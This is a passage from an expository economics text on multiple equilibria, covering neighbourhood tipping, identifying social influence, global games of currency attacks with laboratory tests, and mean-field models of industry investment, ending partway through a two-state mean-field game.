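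### Tipping in American neighbourhoods

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that white residents' preferences about their neighbours could make a neighbourhood tip: once the minority share passes some point, some white families leave, which leads others to leave, until none remain. Card, Mas and Rothstein tested this in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), using US census data on neighbourhoods from 1970 to 2000.

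In their model, homes go to the highest bidders, and white families bid less as the minority share rises beyond some level. A neighbourhood can then have a stable mixed equilibrium, an unstable one with a higher minority share, and a stable one with no white residents. If minority families' demand for homes grows, the two mixed equilibria move towards each other, merge and disappear, like the lowest and middle equilibria in the table above. Card and colleagues call the minority share at which this happens the tipping point. Volpe and others use that term for the unstable equilibrium. No neighbourhood would stay close to an unstable equilibrium for long, but many could remain just below the tipping point that Card and colleagues define.

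The model predicts that the white population should change smoothly with the initial minority share, except for a sharp drop at the tipping point. Nobody knows in advance where that point is, and a search for the largest drop will find one even in random data. For Chicago in the 1970s, Card and colleagues therefore searched for the tipping point in two-thirds of the neighbourhoods and used the rest to check the result. They estimated that it was at a minority share of 5.7%. In the remaining third, the white population grew over the decade in neighbourhoods just below that share and fell substantially in those just above it.

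Most cities showed a similar though less extreme pattern, with tipping points between 5% and 20%. An earlier version, *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation in Neighborhoods and Schools*, put the centre of the range at 13% and found that the pattern weakened in the 1990s but did not disappear. The drops remained after Card and colleagues controlled for poverty, unemployment and housing. In the 2007 working paper, the drops were as strong in the suburbs as near neighbourhoods with many minority residents, which Card and colleagues took as evidence ruling out the main alternative explanations. Cities where white residents expressed more tolerant racial attitudes had higher tipping points, as the model predicts. Rents and house prices did not jump at the tipping point, but the model does not require a jump.

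William Easterly had earlier concluded from the same data that racial shares change smoothly. Averaging across places with different tipping points can hide a break by turning a jump into a slope, so Card and colleagues also count a steep slope over a narrow range as tipping. But such a slope could also arise with only one equilibrium, because if the slope of the response map is just below 1, a small shift in demand can move the equilibrium a long way. The study by Card and colleagues is therefore good evidence that white families responded strongly to the minority share, and somewhat weaker evidence that the same neighbourhood could have had two different stable outcomes.

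### Social influence or shared circumstances

Average choices alone cannot show how strongly people respond to others' choices. Suppose that 93% of people in one village choose +1 and 7% do in another. The villages could be at the two stable equilibria for βJ = 1.5 with no bias (h = 0). Or people in both villages could ignore what others do (J = 0), while local circumstances favour +1 in the first village (βh = 1.29) and −1 in the second (βh = −1.29). For any J and any average strictly between −1 and 1, some value of h fits exactly.

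Measuring people's circumstances does not always reveal how strongly they influence each other. If best responses follow a straight line with a slope of 1/2, as in the quadratic example, the multiplier doubles the effect of any change in circumstances, which produces the same result as a change twice as large with no social influence. The econometrician Charles Manski called this the reflection problem. Brock and Durlauf showed that researchers can avoid it when people choose between two options, because on an S-shaped curve the effect of a change in circumstances depends on the current average in a way that reveals J. This works only if researchers observe all the circumstances that matter.

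Volpe's remedy for unobserved circumstances is to compare different kinds of people in the same place. For boys and girls in a classroom who share an unobserved influence α, such as a good teacher, the equilibrium equations with logistic tastes are

artanh(m_b)/β = h_b + α + J_bb m_b + J_bg m_g,

artanh(m_g)/β = h_g + α + J_gb m_b + J_gg m_g,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh and J_bg is the pull of girls' choices on boys. Subtracting one equation from the other removes α. What remains identifies differences such as J_bb − J_gb, which is how much more boys' choices affect boys than girls. In data from a Tennessee experiment that assigned pupils to classrooms at random, Volpe finds that boys and girls conform much more to their own gender. But the method cannot recover the single J of the original model. If everyone influences everyone equally, all the differences are zero, just as they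 are when nobody influences anyone.

Small groups cause a further problem because people respond to the average they expect, while researchers observe the realised average, which differs from it by chance. Volpe shows that ignoring this difference can seriously bias estimates, even with data on a great many groups. The proposed correction splits each group at random and uses the average in one half as an instrument for the average in the other. This works because the chance errors in the two halves are independent.

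More data on one group may not improve estimates of a model's parameters. Holehouse and Pollitt simulated a population with two stable averages and tried to recover the parameters from a period when the population stayed near one of them. The estimates were poor even when the period was long, because a model with only one stable average fits such data well.

In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds of a game in fixed, anonymous groups of five. In each round, players chose how much to contribute to a common pool, up to 12 lempiras (average daily income is about 50 lempiras). Contributions soon separated into a high and a low path, and few players later switched. Groups in which at least about 60% of members contributed more than the norm in the early rounds were very likely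 to finish on the high path.

Players could not see each other's choices until a round was over, so imitation could not explain similarity within a round. That similarity largely vanished once Papamichalis and colleagues controlled for each player's usual generosity and for shocks that affected a whole village in a given round. The effect of the others' contributions in the previous round remained and was close to one for one. This is strong evidence of social influence, but it does not show how many equilibria there are. A straight-line response with a slope of exactly 1 would keep a group wherever it started, so groups could stay far apart without being drawn to two particular levels.

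## Attacking a currency when success depends on how many join

A speculator who attacks a fixed exchange rate borrows the currency and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less after a devaluation. A single speculator's sales make no difference, but if enough speculators join in, defending the rate becomes too costly and the government lets the currency fall. Joining is therefore more attractive when others join, as with the choices in the previous section, where varied tastes could leave only one equilibrium. Slight differences in what speculators know can have the same effect, even if they all want the same thing.

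Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use a very simple payoff, which extends a two-player example by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. They describe it as a decision to invest, but it fits an attack equally well. Staying out yields 0, and joining yields

θ − 1 + l,

where l is the share of the other players who join and θ measures how weak the currency is.

Suppose first that everyone knows θ. If θ is above 1, joining is profitable even for someone who joins alone. If it is below 0, joining loses money even when everyone does it. If it is between 0 and 1, someone who joins gains θ if all the others join and loses 1 − θ if none do. "All join" and "none join" are then both equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs.

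### Adding a little noise

Now suppose players cannot observe θ exactly. Each receives a private signal x, which equals θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Before the signals arrive, players consider every value of θ equally likely. A player with signal x then expects θ to be x on average. Another player's signal has its own error, so the first player expects that signal to be normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ√2.

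Suppose that all the others join if their signals are above some cutoff k. The player expects a share Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)) of them to stay out, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The expected payoff from joining is then

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

If the other players join only above some cutoff, a player's expected payoff from joining rises with their signal x, so their best response is also to join above some cutoff. If everyone uses the same cutoff k, a player whose signal is exactly k must be indifferent. Each other player's signal is then equally likely to be above or below k, so the expected payoff from joining is k − 1/2. The cutoff must therefore be 1/2.

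Eliminating dominated strategies, as in the guessing game, shows that there are no other equilibria. With σ = 0.1, for example, nobody with a signal below 0 joins. Even if everyone with a signal above 0 joined, a player with a signal below 0.15 would expect too many others to stay out, so nobody below 0.15 joins either. The same reasoning raises this bound to 0.25, 0.31, 0.36 and eventually 1/2. Similarly, everyone with a signal above 1 joins, and repeating the argument lowers that bound to 0.85, 0.75 and eventually 1/2.

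Even a very small σ has a large effect because it changes the slope of the response map from the others' cutoff to a player's best cutoff. If σ is zero, this map lies on the diagonal between 0 and 1, as in the guessing game with p = 1. For example, if everyone else attacks whenever θ is above 0.3, the best response is to do the same. Every cutoff from 0 to 1 is then an equilibrium. Any noise at all brings the slope below 1 and leaves a single fixed point.

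But with little noise the slope is just below 1, so elimination is slow. It takes 13 rounds to bring the lower bound within 0.01 of the answer when σ is 0.1, and more than a hundred when σ is 0.01. Both are far more than the one or two steps common in Nagel's guessing experiment.

### Why the number of players drops out

Players can find the cutoff without this chain of reasoning. Morris and Shin show that a player need only estimate θ from the signal, assume every share of joiners from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and choose the better action. Joining then has an expected payoff of x − 1/2.

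For the player at the cutoff, this assumption is exactly right. If the true state is θ, another player's signal is above x with probability

1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ).

In the limit game, this is also the share who join. Given x, (x − θ)/σ has a standard normal distribution. Applying the standard normal distribution function to it gives a number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the share of joiners is equally likely to take any value in that range. Players learn about θ from their signals, but not whether they are more or less optimistic than the others.

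With N players, each of the other N − 1 joins independently with that same probability. Averaging over the possible values of this probability makes every number of joiners from 0 to N − 1 equally likely, each with probability 1/N. The expected share of the others who join is again 1/2, and the cutoff is also 1/2, whether there are two players or a continuum.

As with the choices in the previous section, this depends on the payoff being linear in the others' average. Suppose instead that an attack succeeds if at least half of all players join, including the player deciding. With two players, one attacker is half the population, so the attack always succeeds, while in the limit game the marginal player expects success only half the time.

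The players would all gain by joining together whenever θ is above 0, but in the unique equilibrium they stay out if θ is below 1/2. This holds even when the noise is tiny and they are nearly certain that joining together would benefit them all.

### The currency-attack model

Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, wanted to explain why attacks happen when they do. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism had been vulnerable for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. A model with two equilibria can explain why a crisis was possible during those periods, but not why it came when it did.

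In the model, a continuum of speculators faces a government that holds its currency at a rate e. Let s be the strength of the economy, so a high s now makes an attack less attractive. Without the government's support, the currency would fall to f(s), which is higher in a stronger economy. Attacking costs t. The government stops defending the rate if the share of speculators who attack reaches a(s), which also rises with s. A speculator who attacks earns e − f(s) − t if the attack succeeds and loses t if it fails.

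Suppose everyone knows the economy's strength, s. If s is very low, the government gives up defending the currency even if nobody attacks. If s is very high, the currency would fall too little to cover the cost of attacking. In the middle range, which Morris and Shin call "ripe for attack", a successful attack and no attack are both equilibria. If traders instead get slightly noisy private signals of s, the currency falls exactly when s is below a single critical value.

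As the noise becomes negligible, the marginal speculator considers every share of attackers equally likely, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − a(s). The critical strength therefore satisfies

(1 − a(s))(e − f(s)) = t.

The 1998 paper gave a different formula, which in effect set the probability of success at one half regardless of a(s). Frank Heinemann found the error, and Morris and Shin printed the correction in *Global Games*.

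For example, let a(s) = s and e − f(s) = 1 − s, so the condition becomes (1 − s)² = t. With t = 0.09, the critical strength is 0.7. If everyone knew s, both outcomes would be equilibria for any s between 0 and 0.91. Raising the cost t to 0.16 lowers the critical strength to 0.6, so economies with strengths between 0.6 and 0.7 are no longer attacked. When s is known, the same increase only lowers the top of the range from 0.91 to 0.84, and the theory still doesn't predict which outcome will occur in most economies.

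### Is multiplicity an artefact?

In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, Morris and Shin (2001) argue that multiple equilibria often result from two assumptions theorists make for convenience. The first is that the state of the economy is common knowledge, and the second is that in equilibrium players are certain what the others will do. Together, these assumptions let players' beliefs shift in perfect coordination for no reason.

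Common knowledge is a demanding condition. In the 1998 model, each signal is within a small amount ε of s, so a speculator knows that s is above 0 if their signal is above ε. To know that everyone else knows it, the speculator needs a signal above 3ε, because another player's signal could be 2ε lower. Each further level requires another 2ε, so any signal supports only a finite number of levels, however small ε is. With ε = 0.01, a speculator with a signal of 0.5 reaches the 25th level but not the 26th.

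Morris and Shin also apply the argument to bank runs. A depositor who leaves money in the bank gets a return θ minus the share of depositors who withdraw. This is the payoff θ − 1 + l, where l is now the share who stay. Gary Gorton had found that American bank panics between 1863 and 1914 occurred when signs of risk crossed a threshold, and took this as evidence against self-fulfilling panics. Morris and Shin point out that such a threshold also arises in their model, even though depositors there run only because they expect others to. They concede that a multiple-equilibrium model could reproduce the pattern under suitable assumptions about what makes beliefs change.

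Vives traces the unique equilibrium to weaker complementarity, because uncertainty about others makes a player's best cutoff less sensitive to the cutoffs they use. This also explains why uniqueness sometimes requires less noise and sometimes more.

### Private and public signals

So far, players have had no shared information about θ. Now suppose that everyone knows θ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation τ, perhaps because of an official report. Each player combines this with their private signal to form a best estimate of θ. Morris and Shin show that players join if this estimate is above a cutoff κ that satisfies

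κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)),

where γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

The right-hand side is the share of other players that the marginal player expects to stay out. If κ is above y, the marginal player must have received a private signal more favourable than the report, and so expects most others to be less optimistic.

The slope of the right-hand side is never more than √γ/√(2π). The equilibrium is therefore unique if

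γ ≤ 2π.

If γ is larger, there are several equilibria for some values of y. The condition is the same for two players as for a continuum.

When private signals are much more precise than public information, the condition for a unique equilibrium is roughly σ ≤ 3.5τ². The more precise the public information is, the larger the factor by which private signals must exceed it in precision. With τ = 0.2, the equilibrium is unique for σ up to 0.13, but with τ = 0.1, σ must be below about 0.035. If τ and σ are both 0.2 and y is 1/2, there are three cutoffs, at 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97.

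Public information has a large effect even when the equilibrium is unique. For τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, lowering y from 1/2 to 1/3 raises the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.82. Someone whose own best estimate of θ is 0.8 now stays out, because the bad public news makes others likely to stay out. Morris and Shin use this effect to explain why financial markets seem to overreact to announcements that contain little news.

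They also cite Michael Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. Companies selling products that people prefer to buy when others do, such as computers and beer, paid more per viewer to reach a large audience at once. This fits the theory, although Chwe had to judge which products belonged in that group.

### When a market price is the public signal

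The condition treats the precision of public information as fixed. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) adds a financial market whose price combines traders' private information and serves as a noisy public signal. When traders' private signals become more precise, so does the price. Multiple equilibria then return when private noise is small, the case in which they had disappeared in the earlier models.

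The formula for γ shows how this can happen. Suppose the price is always as noisy as a private signal, so τ = σ. Then γ = 2/(3σ²), and the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique only if σ is at least 0.33. More precise private information can now remove this guarantee, because the public signal also becomes more precise.

This is a serious objection to calling multiplicity an artefact of common knowledge. The price is noisy and everyone still has private information, so θ is not common knowledge, yet there are several equilibria. The objection also applies outside financial markets, since Angeletos and Werning obtain similar results when players observe one another's actions. They also find that several equilibrium prices can exist, and that less noise can make outcomes more volatile for reasons unrelated to θ even when the equilibrium is unique.

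*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) responds to this objection and two others. Some economists had asked what the noisy signals correspond to in real economies, and comparing the signals' precision means little without an answer. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz had shown that other small departures from common knowledge select other outcomes, so economists need a reason to treat private noise as the natural choice.

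Morris and Shin reply that the noise is only a convenient device and that the result depends on what players believe about their rank. They prove, for a finite number of players, that the outcome is essentially unique if a higher signal never makes players think they rank higher. They compare this to a student who gets a high test score and concludes that the test was easy and others probably did even better. In the simplest case, players always think that every rank is equally likely, as they do when there is no public information.

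This reply makes the theory less dependent on literal signals but doesn't remove the problem with prices. When the price is public, a player whose signal is well above the value implied by the price has good reason to think that most other players' signals are lower. Players with higher signals then expect to rank higher, and the condition fails. The original claim is therefore best read as a conditional one, that private information produces a unique equilibrium if public information, including what people learn from prices and from each other, is imprecise enough.

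Even without public information, a unique equilibrium can still depend on the distribution of the noise. When players have two actions and identical payoffs, the selected equilibrium is the same for any distribution. But *Global Games* describes a two-player game with four actions in which the equilibrium is unique for each distribution and changes with the distribution.

### Fifteen speculators in the laboratory

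Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared public and private information. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students. In 13 sessions, everyone saw the state Y, a number drawn at random between 10 and 90. In the other 12, each student saw only a private signal within 10 of Y.

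Students chose between actions A and B, and the instructions did not mention currencies or attacks. Action A paid a fixed amount, which was 20 in one half of each session and 50 in the other. Action B, the attack, paid Y if enough students chose it and nothing otherwise. In most sessions the number required was (80 − Y)/4, rounded up, so a higher Y meant a larger reward and an easier attack. Students made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds and saw after every round how many had chosen B.

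The global-game prediction uses the rule that every number of other joiners, from 0 to 14, is equally likely. When the safe option A pays 20 and Y is 44, an attack needs nine players, so anyone who joins needs at least eight of the other 14 to join too. Seven of the 15 possible numbers, 8 to 14, are high enough, so the expected payoff from joining is 44 × 7/15, or about 20.5, just above the safe 20. Slightly below Y = 44, the attack needs ten players and the expected payoff drops to about 17.6, so the predicted threshold is 44.

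The table shows the predictions for these sessions and the average thresholds that students without previous experience used in the last four rounds of each half:

| | A pays 20 | A pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of Y with two equilibria, public information | 20 to 76 | 50 to 76 |
| Global-game threshold as noise vanishes | 44 | 64 |
| Equilibrium threshold with the private signals used | 41.8 | 66.0 |
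| Observed, public information | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| Observed, private information | 42.0 | 57.0 |

About 92% of the choices by inexperienced students were consistent with a sensible threshold for attacking. With private signals and a safe payoff of 20, the average threshold was almost exactly as predicted. With a safe payoff of 50, thresholds were much lower than the theory predicts, whether information was private or public. Public information lowered thresholds, which made successful attacks more likely.

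Multiple equilibria did not make behaviour noticeably less predictable. When A paid 20, the value of Y at which attacks began to succeed ranged across sessions from about 33 to 48 with public information and from about 38 to 50 with private signals. Within a session, public information made it slightly easier to predict which attacks would succeed. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that multiple equilibria are not a good reason to expect public information to destabilise markets.

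The experiment supports Morris and Shin on one practical point, that thresholds move with the payoffs in the direction the global-game solution predicts. It gives less support to their explanation, because behaviour was about as orderly when everyone saw Y, so private noise cannot be what made it orderly. A simpler rule, that students act as if each of the others will attack with probability 2/3, fitted the sessions with public information better, although Heinemann and colleagues chose that number after seeing the data.

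Earlier play also seemed to affect thresholds. When A paid 20, thresholds were about five points lower in groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50. These students had coordinated on attacks close to the safe payoff in the first half and may have trusted each other to do so again. A theory with a unique threshold for each set of payoffs does not predict this effect. The experiment did not include a market price, so it could not test the mechanism that Angeletos and Werning describe.

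Earlier work by Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter had also found no significant difference between public and private information. But in their game the global-game prediction coincided with the cautious choice that guards against the worst case, so caution could also explain the result. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) later measured uncertainty about others more directly, by finding the sure payment that people valued as much as taking part in a coordination game. Total behaviour was again fairly predictable despite the multiple equilibria, but none of the Nash equilibria described what individuals did.

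## Firms investing against the long-run state of their industry

A firm that competes on quality has to keep investing, whereas a speculator decides only once whether to attack a currency. The firm's profit today depends on what it invested years ago. In 1994 the economists Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire published the quality ladder model of such an industry. Each firm's product has a quality level x, starting at 0. An investment of a raises quality by one level with probability αa/(1 + αa), where α is a positive constant. Separately, the product falls back one level with probability δ, for example because it becomes outdated.

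Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, use a version for large markets, in which a firm at quality x earns

C(x + 1)^θ/A − da

in each period. Here C and d are constants, θ measures how much buyers care about quality, and A is the population average of (x + 1)^θ. The average covers only the other firms.

### Too many possible industries

The usual solution for such a game is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's investment depends on its own quality and on how many rivals are at each quality level. Even a small industry, with twenty firms and forty quality levels, has about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ possible states. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008), in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, estimate that storing one strategy for such an industry would take more than 20 million gigabytes of memory. It is also hard to believe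 that any manager follows such a strategy.

Weintraub and colleagues propose an "oblivious equilibrium," in which each firm bases its decisions on its own quality and the long-run average state of the industry, and ignores current news about its rivals. Its strategy is then a list of forty numbers, however many firms there are.

With infinitely many firms, a firm loses nothing by ignoring the industry's current state. Individual firms keep rising and falling in quality, but these random changes average out, so the distribution of quality stays constant. This is a stationary mean-field equilibrium. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2010), in *Industry Dynamics*, show that oblivious equilibria approach such equilibria as the market grows, provided that very large firms are rare enough.

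### Matching the assumed distribution

The search for a stationary equilibrium has four steps:

1. Assume a distribution of quality among the other firms. This determines A.
2. Find the best investment at each quality level for a single firm that expects A never to change. If the firm values next period's profit at β times this period's, the value V(x) of being at quality x is the maximum over a of C(x + 1)^θ/A − da + β × (expected value of V next period).
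3. Work out how much of its time a firm investing in this way spends at each quality level in the long run. If all firms invest in this way, these are also the shares of firms at each level.
4. Compare this distribution with the assumed one. If they are the same, it is an equilibrium.

Solving such a model usually takes a computer, but a simple version of a capacity model in Light and Weintraub (2019), *Mean Field Equilibrium*, can be solved with arithmetic. Let x now be a firm's capacity. Firms sell all they can make at a price of p = 12 − A, where A is average capacity. A quarter of each firm's capacity wears out every period, and adding a units costs 2a². A random shock then multiplies the firm's total capacity by 0.8 or 1.2, with equal probability. Firms discount next period's profit by 20%.

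On average, three-quarters of a unit of capacity is left after one period. At a constant price, a unit is therefore worth p(1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 2.5p. New capacity arrives one period later, so it is worth 2p today. Its marginal cost is 4a, so every firm invests a = p/2, whatever its size. Average capacity settles where this investment replaces the quarter that wears out, at 2p. The response map is therefore

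F(A) = 2(12 − A)

for A up to 12, and the equilibrium is A = 8, with a price of 4. The average stays at 8 while individual firms move between 4 and 24, with a standard deviation of about 2.5.

Because F has slope −2, average capacity would overshoot if it jumped from A to the long-run response F(A) each period. But capacity wears out slowly, so if firms treat each period's price as permanent, the average moves only a quarter of the way to F(A) each period. Starting from 0, it rises to 6, 7.5 and 7.9, and converges to 8. Slow wear has the same effect as partial adjustment in the Cournot market.

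### What a firm loses by ignoring its rivals

A finite industry fluctuates, so a firm could gain by watching its rivals. Let V(μ) be what a firm can expect to earn over time with strategy μ in the real industry, and let W(μ) be what it would earn if the industry always stayed at its long-run average. Suppose the firm switches from its oblivious strategy μ to the best strategy μ* that tracks its rivals, while they keep using μ. Its gain is

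V(μ*) − V(μ) = [V(μ*) − W(μ*)] + [W(μ*) − W(μ)] + [W(μ) − V(μ)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because μ is optimal when the industry stays at its long-run average. Each of the other brackets compares the same strategy in the real industry and at the long-run average, so it is at most the discounted sum of the expected differences in profit between the two. If these differences vanish as the market grows, the gain vanishes too.

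Weintraub and colleagues also let firms enter and leave. The number of firms then follows a Poisson distribution in the long run, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean. This number typically varies by about 10% in an industry that averages 100 firms, and by about 1% in one that averages 10,000.

The approximation can be poor even when there are many firms. If one firm accounts for half the total of (x + 1)^θ across the industry, its collapse roughly doubles every rival's revenue, however many rivals there are, and a firm that ignored this would invest badly. Weintraub and colleagues give Microsoft's position in the software industry as an example. Their theorem therefore requires a "light tail", meaning that firms big enough to have a large effect on their rivals' profits must be rare and stay rare as the market grows. In the quality-ladder model with θ below 1, this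 condition holds if average quality stays bounded.

Checking this condition requires computing the equilibrium first, but Adlakha and colleagues give conditions on the model itself. For the quality ladder, they prove that if θ is below 1, a stationary equilibrium exists and every such equilibrium approximates play with many firms.

To see why θ matters, suppose a firm invests the same amount a at every quality level. In the long run, it is r times as likely to be at level x + 1 as at level x, where

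r = (1 − δ)αa/δ.

High quality is rare if r is below 1, and a firm's quality level has no long-run distribution if r is 1 or more. With θ = 1/2, moving from level 0 to level 1 raises (x + 1)^θ, where x is the firm's quality level, by 0.41, but moving from level 99 to level 100 raises it by only 0.05. The incentive to invest therefore fades as quality rises, and above some level firms stop investing. With θ at or above 1, the gain from another level never shrinks. The largest firms may then keep growing until a few of them dominate the market, though Adlakha and colleagues do not prove that this must happen.

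If lagging firms can copy the leaders, quality can also rise without investment. The result of Adlakha and colleagues then also requires r to stay below 1 when a is replaced by the largest possible effect of copying.

The number of firms needed for a good approximation varies widely. Weintraub and colleagues report one example in which the method works well even though the four largest firms have almost the whole market, and another in which it needs more than a thousand firms. In the working-paper version of the same article, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2005) found the approximation often useful with hundreds of firms and sometimes with tens. The method cannot represent collusion, because firms that ignore current news cannot punish a rival for expanding.

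In *Oblivious equilibrium for concentrated industries*, Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub (2015) model concentrated markets by having every firm track the dominant firms and ignore the rest. With one dominant firm and forty quality levels, a small firm's strategy has 1,600 entries instead of 40. In their computational experiments, the method generally worked well in highly concentrated markets.

### Why tougher competition leaves one equilibrium

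Weintraub and colleagues never found more than one oblivious equilibrium in an application, but saw no reason to expect only one in general. For stationary mean-field equilibria, Light and Weintraub supply conditions that guarantee it. They rank industries by how tough the competition is, measured in the capacity example by average capacity. There is at most one equilibrium if:

- A firm always has exactly one best investment.
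- Against any fixed industry, a firm's long-run distribution does not depend on where it starts.
- A firm in a higher state today is at least as likely to be above any given level tomorrow.
- A firm facing a tougher industry is at most as likely to be above any given level tomorrow.
- The ranking covers every pair of industries, and moving firms to higher states never makes an industry less tough. Equally tough industries offer a firm the same profits and the same chances of improving.

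The proof compares two equilibria, one at least as tough as the other. Two firms start in the same state, one in each industry. After one period, the firm in the milder industry has the better distribution of states, and it keeps this lead in every later period. Because both industries are in equilibrium, each firm's distribution eventually becomes that of its own industry. The firms in the milder industry are therefore in higher states, which makes that industry at least as tough as the other. The two must then be equally tough, so firms behave identically in both and the long-run distributions are the same.

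The map from assumed to resulting toughness is decreasing, so it crosses the diagonal only once. This argument requires a single measure of toughness. If profits depended separately on average capacity and average advertising, one equilibrium could have more capacity and another more advertising. The argument would rule out only a pair in which one equilibrium had more of both.

Light and Weintraub say that the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition does not hold in their applications, although one-period profits in the capacity example do satisfy it, because the price falls as average capacity rises. The uniqueness proof for road traffic still does not carry over, because it relied on the fact that no other distribution of drivers would be better on average, and firms that discount the future do not maximise their long-run average profit.

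### From factories to household savings

The theorem applies to both the capacity model and the quality ladder if profits are concave in a firm's own state and tougher competition lowers the gain from improving it. Light and Weintraub also prove that more expensive investment makes competition less tough in equilibrium. Suppose the cost of investment in the capacity example doubles to 4a². If the price stayed at 4, average capacity would fall from 8 to 4. But the price rises as capacity falls, which encourages investment, so the new equilibrium is A = 6 with a price of 6. Firms' responses to each other halve the direct effect, but they would amplify it if firms' choices were strategic complements.

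Their other applications include advertising, where the state is customer goodwill, and online marketplaces, where a seller's state is their average rating and number of reviews. Investment in a marketplace might mean cleaning a rental flat more thoroughly. Better-rated rivals reduce a seller's earnings. There is again one equilibrium, and it moves up if the platform lowers sellers' investment costs. The proof needs the third condition only for the rating. A seller with many reviews may invest less, because one more review barely changes the average.

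The same reasoning applies to households that save in case their earnings fall. In the Bewley–Aiyagari model, which is standard in macroeconomics, each household's labour productivity changes at random. The population average is average savings, which firms use as capital. Higher average savings lower the interest rate and raise wages. The equilibrium is unique if these changes always lead each household to save less, given its current savings and productivity.

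A lower interest rate makes saving less rewarding, but it also leaves savers poorer, so they may save more to make up for it. Light and Weintraub obtain a unique equilibrium when households' relative risk aversion is constant and at most 1, and firms can substitute easily enough between capital and labour. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Macroeconomists often assume it is above 1, so the result does not cover many of their models. Light and Weintraub suggest that weaker conditions may be enough.

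### When rivals' growth encourages investment

If firms sell goods that people use together, such as phones and apps, one firm's growth makes investment more attractive to the others, so the fourth condition fails. Adlakha and Johari (2010) study such games in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, along with computer networks in which each user's security depends on everyone else's. They prove that, as in one-period games with complements, there is a largest and a smallest equilibrium, at least among those in which players in higher states take higher actions. Each equilibrium is now a distribution of players across states, and the largest has at least as many players above any given state as the others.

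Adlakha and Johari also show how players could reach these two equilibria without calculating a long-run distribution. Each period, everyone observes the current distribution, assumes it will last forever, and acts accordingly. This process leads to the smallest equilibrium if everyone starts in the lowest state, and to the largest if everyone starts in the highest.

A change to the capacity example shows when there are several equilibria. Let the price be 1 + kA³, which rises with average capacity A, where k measures the strength of the interaction. Suppose no firm can invest more than 5 per period, which limits average capacity to 20. The response map is now F(A) = 2 + 2kA³, capped at 20.

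| Strength k | Equilibrium values of average capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.2, 5.7 and 20 |
| 0.02 | 20 |

When the interaction is weak, firms would not have enough reason to keep investing at the limit, even in an industry at full capacity. With a strong interaction, growth from any starting point encourages more growth until firms reach the limit. For k = 0.01, an industry that starts with no capacity stops growing at 2.2, while one that starts at 20 stays at 20.

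Dianetti, Federico and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Equilibria in Mean-Field Game Models for Large Oligopolies with Strategic Complementarities*, find a similar pattern in a richer model. It covers a fixed period, so an equilibrium is a path of average capacity over time instead of a constant distribution. All firms start with a capacity of 1. Capacity fluctuates at random but tends to return to 1, and firms can raise it by investing up to a fixed limit. In the main numerical example, a firm with capacity x receives a price of

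(1.2m)^3.8/√x,

where m is the geometric mean of all firms' capacities. Doubling m multiplies the price by about 14.

Dianetti and colleagues started from an assumed path for m and repeatedly computed the best response. Low initial guesses led to one equilibrium, with little investment, and high guesses led to another, in which capacity grew over time. When they varied the exponent 3.8, their measure of interaction strength, they found two equilibria for intermediate values and only one above or below that range. In a second example, capacity decayed at a constant rate instead of returning to 1. The range with two equilibria was much wider, and average capacity in the low equilibrium fell almost to zero by the end.

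Repeated best response generally misses unstable equilibria, such as the one at 5.7 in the table, so their examples may have a third equilibrium between the two they found. It is also less clear how well the limit game describes real markets of this kind because, as Adlakha and Johari point out, an industry of complementary goods may have only a few firms.

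## Players who move between two states to join the majority

In most of the industry models above, an equilibrium is an average that stays constant. In a game with a deadline, the average keeps changing, so players have to forecast its whole path. *On the convergence problem in mean field games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) studies a game of this kind simple enough to solve by hand. With a continuum of players, the game can have three equilibria, but with any finite number of players who can see each other, it has only one.

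Each player is in one of two states, −1 or +1, like a software developer who works on one of two rival platforms. Players can switch states until a deadline T, but not instantly. A player chooses a switching rate a, which gives a probability of about a × dt of switching within a short time dt. The player incurs a penalty of a²/2 per unit of time, so doubling the rate quadruples the penalty.

At the deadline, a player in state x receives x times the average state of the other players. If that average is 0.6, a player at +1 receives 0.6 and a player at −1 loses 0.6. Before the deadline, payoffs do not depend on where the majority is. Each state becomes more attractive as more players choose it, so the game violates the monotonicity condition that made traffic equilibria unique.

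### One equation runs backward, the other forward

In the limit game, everyone takes the path of the population average as given. Let m(t) be the average at time t, m₀ its initial value and M its value at the deadline. Let z(t) be how much more a player at +1 can expect to earn from time t onwards, after switching costs, than a player at −1. At the deadline, z equals M − (−M) = 2M.

Suppose that M is positive. Players at +1 then stay where they are. A player at −1 who switches at rate a gains az per unit of time on average and pays a²/2, so the best rate is a = z, and the net gain is z²/2. The chance to switch makes it less of a disadvantage to be at −1, especially when there is plenty of time left. The advantage of +1 is therefore small at first and grows towards the deadline:

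dz/dt = z²/2, with z(T) = 2M.

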